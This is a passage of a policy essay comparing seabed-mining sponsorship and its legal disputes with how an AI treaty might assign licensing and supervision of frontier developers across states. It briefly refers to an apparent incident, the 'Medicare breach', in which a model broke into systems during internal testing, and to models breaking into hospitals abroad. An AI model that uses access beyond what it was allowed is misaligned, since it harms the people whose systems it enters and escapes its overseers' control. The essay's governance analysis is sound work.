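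Access to reserved sites explains the choice of Nauru and Tonga at least as well as leniency does. A Canadian company could not explore a reserved site under Canada's sponsorship, however strict or lenient Canada was. Lockheed Martin, an American company, worked through a British subsidiary because the United States had not joined the Convention and so could not sponsor anyone. Britain already had a seabed mining law, so it was not an obvious place to escape supervision.

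Even so, a sponsor chosen for access can turn out to be lenient. Nauru has an interest in keeping its only seabed project, which may discourage it from being strict. The problem can grow, as it did in shipping. States agreed that a ship must have a "genuine link" to the country whose flag it flies, but never defined the link well enough to stop owners from choosing flags to save money. The Authority's treatment of effective control is likewise too loose to stop companies from choosing lenient sponsors.

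### The small states' case for foreign partners

Small states see sponsorship as their way to share in the common heritage of mankind, which already belongs partly to them. The Chamber noted that the rules reserve half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing countries, so that these countries can take part on an equal footing (paragraph 163).

A rule against foreign-owned contractors would leave the poorest members with no way to use their right to participate. Nauru told the Authority in 2010 that it had neither the money nor the technology to explore a reserved site, and that it needed private partners just as other developing countries need foreign investment. Under such a rule, the reserved sites would be left to states such as China, whose own companies can finance the work.

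It is also somewhat unfair to treat foreign ownership as suspicious only when the sponsor is poor, since a British company with an American parent raised the same question of control. The Metals Company has argued that its model lets developing states benefit without bearing the commercial and technical risk. Some partnerships also look like real cooperation. The Commission regarded the joint venture between a Cook Islands state company and a Belgian contractor as an example, although the Cook Islands remain responsible for the contract.

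These arguments make a good case for foreign capital, but a weaker one for letting the parent company's home state stay out of sponsorship. The company's claim about risk leaves out Nauru's concern in 2010 that it might owe compensation for damage. A partnership in Kiribati shows how little the local partner may contribute. The state company, Marawa, gave DeepGreen exclusive rights to explore and mine its site in return for a royalty. According to Greenpeace, Marawa had no office or budget of its own, and the Commission had doubts about who controlled it.

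The Authority's members could keep the partnerships and still address the problem of companies choosing lenient sponsors. They could let a developing state use foreign capital on a reserved site if the parent company's home state also accepted the duties of a sponsor, which would make both states potentially liable. This would probably require changing the rules on reserved sites. The legal scholar Klaas Willaert has proposed the smaller step of making companies disclose their agreements with developing states, perhaps with minimum standards for sharing the proceeds.

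The Convention does not oblige Canada to become a second sponsor, so Canada might refuse, which would end some projects. But a government with more officials and money than Nauru's would at least have had to decide whether it was willing to take responsibility for the company.

### Which state would license an AI developer

An AI treaty would immediately face the question of control, because a frontier developer can have ties to several countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company is American, and its models can run in Google data centres around the world. There are three ways a treaty could assign the duty to license and supervise the company.

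| Licensing state | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is incorporated | Easy to verify | A company can register elsewhere at little cost |
| Where the parent company is based | Reaches the people who decide | Ownership may be divided or hidden |
| Where the data centre stands | Officials can inspect it and cut its power | A developer can split training between countries |

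Incorporation alone would be the worst basis for deciding which state is responsible for an AI developer, and a treaty that relied on it would repeat the Authority's mistake. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses an Amazon data centre complex in Indiana. A company can also incorporate in one country and keep its staff and computers in others.

The location of the computers is a better test because a large data centre is hard to hide. But it can miss the developer when a company trains its model on rented computers abroad. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They trained a model on about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States restricted from export to China. They rented the servers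 through a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, and took the results home.

The arrangement may well have been legal, and it was small by the standards of frontier training. But much like some seabed sponsorships, it combined a Malaysian shell company with a foreign developer. Malaysia could have inspected the servers, but only China had power over the people who kept the model.

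A treaty should therefore require two licences when the data centre and the real owner are in different states. The host state would check the site and the training run. The owner's home state would supervise the company's safety decisions, including any release of the model. This resembles the Convention's rule on second sponsors, except that control would mean economic control. AI has no reserved sites, so this stricter definition would not deny anyone a promised share.

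The main drawback is that each government might leave supervision to the other. A treaty could reduce this risk by specifying which state must carry out each check and by making both liable if a failure of supervision causes damage. It would also need a rule for companies with no dominant owner, perhaps one based on where senior managers make decisions about training and release.

### What ties developers to their present homes

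A company can register abroad in days, but to move its frontier training there it needs chips and electricity on a huge scale. Most of this capacity is in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its sample and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the shares are approximate.

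According to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the United States accounted for about 45 per cent of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. These figures include ordinary computing, but they suggest that several regions could host large sites, even if American companies dominate frontier training.

The largest system in the Pilz study, in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 chips worth $7 billion in March 2025 and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. A country such as Nauru could not supply that much electricity, so the smallest states are unlikely to become havens for training, but a wealthy state with plentiful energy could. The time needed to build a new site would do little to stop companies from moving, since xAI, which owns the Memphis site, says it installed the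 first 100,000 chips there in 122 days.

The United Arab Emirates is the most important test so far. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The country offers energy and investment, among other attractions, and the project does not show that OpenAI wanted to escape American rules. The project also depended on American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company building the site, subject to security and reporting conditions.

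Export controls can therefore restrain a developer that wants to train abroad. In January 2025 the United States issued a stricter rule that would have required American cloud companies that wanted a general authorisation to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the country. It would also have restricted exports of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

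Export controls on chips are mainly meant to protect national security and keep technology from rivals, so officials may approve a data centre that is secure against theft even if its host state has no law on model safety. The controls also work only as long as the country that controls the chips wants them to. They do little to restrict a finished model, which a company can copy to another country far more easily than it can move a data centre.

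Skilled staff also tie a developer to a state, though more weakly. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it kept the company's main base in London, where the researchers already worked. But a developer can leave its researchers where they are and train its models abroad. The researchers' location matters more if the treaty makes it part of the test for a licence.

The need for customers may be the strongest check on moving to a lenient country, because a developer that moves still wants to sell in Europe and the United States. Shipping offers a precedent, since ports can inspect and detain ships whatever flag they fly. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to models trained elsewhere. Such rules make moving less attractive, but they offer little protection against an accident during testing or a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

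### How to recognise an escape

There appears to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving to another country to avoid safety rules. Such rules are recent, and few would have given a developer much reason to leave, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that developers would stay if a treaty required strict licences.

Manus, which builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Many observers thought it wanted easier access to American investors and technology. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with export controls. The case shows that an AI company can change its legal home quickly, and that the state it leaves may still assert authority over it.

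A company's threat to leave can also influence officials even if the company never moves. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans. When California's attorney general agreed the next month not to oppose the restructuring, he listed a commitment to remain in the state among the concessions he had won. This suggests that officials value a developer's presence enough to bargain for it, although the dispute was not about safety testing.

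If several developers moved training abroad shortly before a licensing rule took effect, while companies below the rule's threshold stayed, avoiding the rule would be a likely motive. The evidence would be stronger if the new site had more expensive power or slower access to chips, because ordinary business reasons would then explain less. It would be especially suspicious if a developer moved only its registration and kept its managers and engineers where they were.

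Investigators would also want to see the agreement with the host government. A promise of cheap land would prove little, but a promise not to inspect or not to change the safety rules would be close to what the Chamber meant by convenience. Investigators would also need to consider the host's later conduct. Nauru's record is hard to judge partly because its law is public but very little of its supervision is. An AI treaty could require states to publish licence decisions, inspections and penalties, with trade secrets removed.

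Before the rules took effect, regulators would need to record facts such as where each developer trains its models, who owns the site and which officials supervise it. Otherwise, a company could move to avoid licensing and claim it was following an earlier expansion plan.

A developer has little reason to look abroad for a lenient state if its own government does not require a licence, as in the United States in mid-2026.

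## Whether the duties hold when a powerful state stays outside

The United States is outside the Convention and so cannot sponsor seabed miners, but it is now offering to license them itself. Under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore and mine beyond national jurisdiction. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up these permits. The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of the Nauru and Tonga contractors, applied the same month through an American subsidiary, The Metals Company USA. If this route works, a company can avoid the duties that come with sponsorship by applying to NOAA instead.

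### What the United States has licensed

Congress passed the 1980 Act as an interim measure while governments were negotiating the Convention. NOAA issued exploration licences under it in the 1980s, and Lockheed Martin still holds two, but nobody has mined commercially under the Act.

In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company USA applied for both the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Parts of that area overlap the blocks that the Authority has assigned to the company's Nauru and Tonga contractors.

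Several announcements since then have sounded like permits but were not. On 28 April NOAA found that the combined application fully complied with the Act, which moved it to the next stage of review. In May the agency certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. The headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) is misleading, because the article explains that certification only lets NOAA start on an environmental impact statement. The public must then be able to comment before the agency decides. On 30 September two conservation groups sued over a certification, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They argue that NOAA withheld the documents people needed to comment.

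On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA therefore appears to have issued no new licence or permit by 9 November. The legal scholar Naim Mathlouthi (2026) was premature in writing that the United States had begun to license commercial recovery.

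The American process involves real supervision. NOAA must assess the environmental impact and may not issue a permit if it expects a significant adverse effect. People whose legal interests are at stake can sue in federal court to enforce the Act against the agency or a permit holder. A company might face closer scrutiny from NOAA than from a sponsor with a handful of officials. But the United States grants these permits without the Authority's approval, and it accepts no treaty duty to other states to supervise the miner or pay for damage.

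### The Authority's inquiry

On 21 July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its Secretary-General to seek information from contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. The Council named no company, but Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) called the decision an oblique reference to The Metals Company.

According to ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and every one replied that it had nothing to report. Nauru's contractor added that the Council's decision was unlawful. In March the Legal and Technical Commission chose two contractors for further questions. It asked Nauru's contractor whether it had done anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention, whether it had acted inconsistently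 with its own exclusive rights, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders.

The question about data may be the most important. The American application relies on more than a decade of research by the company and its partners, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. If some of this research came from work under the Authority's contracts, the contractors may have helped the American project even if they sent no ships. But the company has also put much of its environmental data into the Authority's open database, and it would be hard to object to anyone using that. The Commission would need to know which unpublished data was shared and what the contracts allowed.

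Nauru's contractor asked the Commission to explain its procedure and the legal basis for its questions. The Commission's chair replied in May that she could not answer until the members next met. On 5 June the contractor brought a claim against the Authority before the Chamber, and Tonga's contractor brought a parallel claim. These were the first disputes between opposing parties that the Chamber had heard.

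The Authority argued that the Convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how it uses its discretion. The judges replied that they could still review whether its procedure was fair. On 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and clarify its questions, as ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber delivers its Order in Case concerning an inquiry* (2026) explains. They declined to suspend the inquiries.

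The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents the orders as confirming that its subsidiaries have legal rights to due process, but the Chamber found only that such rights were plausible, which is enough for an interim order. Paragraph 63 may help the Authority later, because the judges noted there that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract expressly permit.

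Each side had to report on its compliance by 31 August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), published on 20 November, mentions no later ruling.

Meanwhile, the Council extended the Nauru contract by five years, two days before it was due to expire on 22 July. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) complained that the Council had rewarded The Metals Company. The Council could hardly have refused, since the Authority had promised the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry. The extension also keeps the contractor subject to the Authority's inspections. But it suits the contractor, because its exclusive rights keep the Authority's other contractors off the site while its American sister company seeks permission to mine some of the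 same seabed.

### What Nauru and Tonga did as sponsors

Nauru asked to take part in the case. The Authority wanted the Chamber to withdraw Nauru's invitation, but the judges held that a sponsoring state's right to participate covers interim proceedings too. Nauru's vice-president, Lionel Aingimea, spoke at the July hearing, and his government supported its contractor's complaint.

Tonga's role is less clear. The Chamber's order in the Nauru case lists no Tongan speaker at the joint hearing, though it may have left out anyone who spoke only about the other claim. The Metals Company has announced an updated sponsorship agreement with Tonga, so Tonga does not seem to be planning to withdraw.

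A diligent sponsor could have used its own legal powers to put the Commission's questions to its contractor, then passed on the answers. It could also have ordered the contractor not to share unpublished data with the American subsidiary. Neither government appears to have announced taking either step. Nauru has a financial reason to be careful. A mine under an American permit would not need a sponsor, so Nauru could lose the royalties it was hoping for unless it has negotiated a share.

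### What binds a state outside the Convention

The United States does not accept that the Convention's rules on seabed mining are customary international law, according to Mondaq. It treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The 1980 Act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed, so the government can say it claims no territory when it allows companies to take nodules.

*UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, a post on an Arctic University of Norway blog, supports part of this position. It argues that the ban on appropriating the Area was a new rule that governments negotiated for the treaty. States have respected the ban since then, but most of them had promised to, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they would feel bound without a treaty.

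The other side can point to the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the common heritage, which no state opposed, and to more than 30 years in which states respected the ban. Yet the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), a note by the Secretary-General, acknowledges that no international tribunal has explicitly declared the principle to be customary law. The United States could also argue that it objected from the start, since customary law generally does not bind a state that consistently opposed a rule while it was forming.

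Mathlouthi avoids this dispute by treating pollution separately from ownership. He argues that even if the United States may take the nodules, customary law still requires it to prevent serious pollution, supervise miners with due diligence and assess the impact beforehand. His evidence includes American practice and Article 24 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States joined. That article requires states to make rules against pollution from exploiting the seabed. Article 209(2) of the Law of the Sea Convention is stricter, requiring national rules to be at least as effective as international ones. He accepts that it does not bind a non-party, but he thinks a court could use it as evidence of what diligence requires.

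This argument is much safer than the one about ownership, because the Chamber and the ICJ have already recognised customary duties to assess impacts and prevent environmental harm. Mathlouthi also notes that a sediment plume will spread beyond the licensed area. If it buried another contractor's nodules, that contractor's sponsoring state could complain of actual damage. He concludes that leaving the Authority's system concentrates responsibility on the licensing state, which is right in the sense that the United States alone would write the rules, issue the permit and supervise the work.

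But the United States might comply with much of this already. NOAA plans to publish impact statements, so a claimant would probably have to argue that they were inadequate, which is harder than showing that there were none. The claimant would also need a court with jurisdiction over the United States.

The Secretary-General proposed in June 2026 that the Authority's Assembly ask the Chamber for another advisory opinion. The draft questions were whether the ban on appropriating the Area has become customary international law, and how far members must refuse to recognise claims to the seabed or to minerals taken outside the treaty. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026), the African Group, Germany and Indonesia were among those supporting a request in principle. Australia, Canada, Norway and others thought it premature. In October, Mathlouthi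 was still recommending that the Council request an opinion, which suggests the Assembly had not done so.

The members' caution is understandable. If the judges found that the ban was not customary international law, the United States could cite the ruling against the Authority. The draft also left out the question of whether a non-party that licenses mining owes other states duties to prevent pollution, on which the Authority has the better case.

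### The companies that American miners need

Parties to the Convention could make American-licensed mining much harder without any ruling against the United States. Article 139 requires every party to ensure that its nationals, and companies they effectively control, follow the treaty's rules in the Area. UiT's *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* argues that this duty applies even when no state has sponsored the work.

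According to the post, the American applications have a practical weakness. An applicant must show that it will have the technology to explore, but the current applicants mostly rely on other companies for it. One applicant, American Deep Sea Minerals, lists four suitable ships, which fly the flags of the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. All three countries are parties to the Convention and could forbid the ships to take part.

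If The Metals Company USA caused damage under an American permit, several states might have to answer for it.

| State | Link to the project | Possible duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues the permit | Customary duty to prevent pollution | No court has general jurisdiction |
| Canada | Home of the parent company | Restrain the parent and its subsidiary | Canada is not the sponsor |
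| Malta | Flag of the ship *Hidden Gem* | Keep its ship out of unauthorised mining | The ship's role must count as an activity in the Area |
| Switzerland and the Netherlands | Links to the engineering group Allseas | Restrain the group | Each may say the other controls it |
| Nauru and Tonga | Sponsor sister companies | Stop their contractors from helping | Their contractors would not be mining |

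The treaty parties in the table, unlike the United States, can be taken to the Chamber without agreeing to each case. Their duty to restrain their nationals is therefore easier to enforce than the United States' duty under customary international law, even though the United States would be more directly responsible for the mine.

The extent of this duty is uncertain. The 2011 opinion concerned sponsors, and the Chamber did not consider what a state like Canada must do about a project it never sponsored. A mining ship's work can reasonably be counted as an activity in the Area, but it is less clear that a bank's loan or a university's survey counts. Processing ashore does not count, but the separate rule against recognising rights to minerals taken outside the treaty might still cover a smelter that bought the nodules. This is one reason the Secretary-General wanted an opinion on that rule.

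Most parties have not begun to write this duty into their national laws, according to the post. IISD noted that members unanimously supported the Authority's exclusive mandate at the July meeting, but a government can voice that support without giving anything up. To act on it, Canada would have to confront one of its own companies and probably the United States.

### Why AI treaty parties would have less leverage

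An AI treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the leading frontier developers, whereas the seabed treaty covers the large majority of contractors even without the United States. The remaining parties to an AI treaty might supervise Google DeepMind's work in London, a few smaller developers and the foreign data centres that American companies use.

American seabed miners still need a federal permit, which requires an impact assessment, but American AI developers needed no federal licence in mid-2026. If the United States stayed outside an AI treaty, its developers could therefore face fewer domestic safeguards than its seabed miners do.

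Treaty parties could still refuse to supply AI developers in countries that stayed outside, just as they could withhold ships from American miners. American developers depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But if the Netherlands stopped selling those machines to chipmakers that supply American developers, it would damage its own biggest technology company and provoke its most powerful ally. A ban on chartering survey ships to American miners would do far less harm to the country that imposed it.

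### Whether a central body would solve the problem

A sceptic could conclude that national licensing is hopeless and that only a central international body could control such powerful states. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI and that its members ban all other such work. This would prevent governments from competing to be lenient, and nobody would have to prove that a national regulator had been careless.

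The seabed is a poor precedent for solving this problem with a central licensing body, because the Authority already is one. Its 168 member states and the European Union agree that it alone may authorise mining in the Area, yet the United States, which has not joined, is considering issuing its own permits. Like a treaty on national duties, a central body cannot bind a state that refuses to join. It would also require governments to give up more control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Both countries later accepted a treaty under which governments kept their own nuclear programmes.

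A central AI body could be harder to defy if it physically controlled the chips needed for frontier training. But the United States and China would first have to give it that control, and a government willing to do that would presumably also accept a duty to supervise its own companies.

### Whether binding duties are possible or wise

Other sceptics doubt that the leading powers will accept any binding duty. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that once the American and Chinese governments understood what was at stake, each would fear that a delay of a few months could leave it permanently behind, and that a state could break out of an agreement too easily. On this view, a duty of due diligence would also be unwise, because the more honest government would slow its companies while its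 rival only claimed to.

American policy has been close to this view. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump promised not to hold the industry back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The White House accord he signed the same day is voluntary.

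China has been more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and the Chinese government has said the United Nations should have a central role. But neither government has offered to accept liability to other states.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Nothing in these reports suggests that either government accepted a duty to supervise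 developers or pay for damage.

The incident channel could still lead to a binding duty, because governments promise warnings more readily than compensation. Five months after Chernobyl in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents that could cause harm across borders. The United States, China and Russia are parties. A similar duty for AI would not require anyone to admit negligence, and it would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Aschenbrenner's objection also largely does not apply, since a state gains little in a race by hiding that its model has broken into a hospital abroad.

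His objection is stronger against duties that slow development, such as compulsory testing before a training run. Each government would want proof that the other was testing too, and secrecy makes that hard to provide. But this is mainly a reason to start with duties that other states can check. Rivalry does not rule out every binding duty, since the two countries compete in space and have both accepted strict liability for spacecraft.

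### Market access, chips and insurance

Supporters of national duties can reply that outsiders need not consent if they want something the parties control, most obviously access to customers. A group of countries could refuse to let a developer sell its models there unless it opened them to evaluation, reported incidents promptly and accepted claims in local courts. The conditions could also cover internal tests, where the Medicare breach began.

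The European Union's earlier attempt to do this with airlines shows the danger of retaliation. In 2012 it began to apply its carbon market to flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Its highest court had approved the rule, and foreign airlines could hardly abandon European airports. But China told its airlines not to take part without official permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for intercontinental flights, and the Union did so. A condition on AI models would face the same two governments, so it would probably need support from more countries and have to be less expensive to meet, such as a reporting requirement.

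Withholding chips would put less pressure on the United States, because it controls much of their design and can restrict exports itself. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would be a strong way to enforce the duties if the United States took part. Without the United States, the other chip-producing countries would be trying to restrain a country that many of them rely on for defence. China is already trying to replace the chips it cannot buy because of American export controls, so a threat to withhold chips would give it less and less reason to accept inspections.

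Insurance may be more promising because it requires so little of the outside government. Under the international convention on liability for oil pollution, each party must ensure that any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk has insurance or other security when it enters the party's ports, wherever the ship is registered. The United States is not a party, but an American tanker carrying that much oil to Rotterdam still needs this insurance or security. Victims can also claim directly from the insurer.

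A country could likewise require any developer that sells models there to insure against damage caused by its agents, and let victims sue the insurer in local courts. If Australia had had such a rule in June 2026, with strict liability and cover for investigation costs, Services Australia could have claimed those costs regardless of what American officials knew. The rule would compensate victims but would not make the United States supervise OpenAI. The insurer, however, would have reason to check the company's tests before setting a premium.

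Such a rule would work only if insurers would sell the cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Insurers might cover a break-in at a government website up to a modest cap, but they are unlikely to cover a model that could shut down hospitals in many countries at once.
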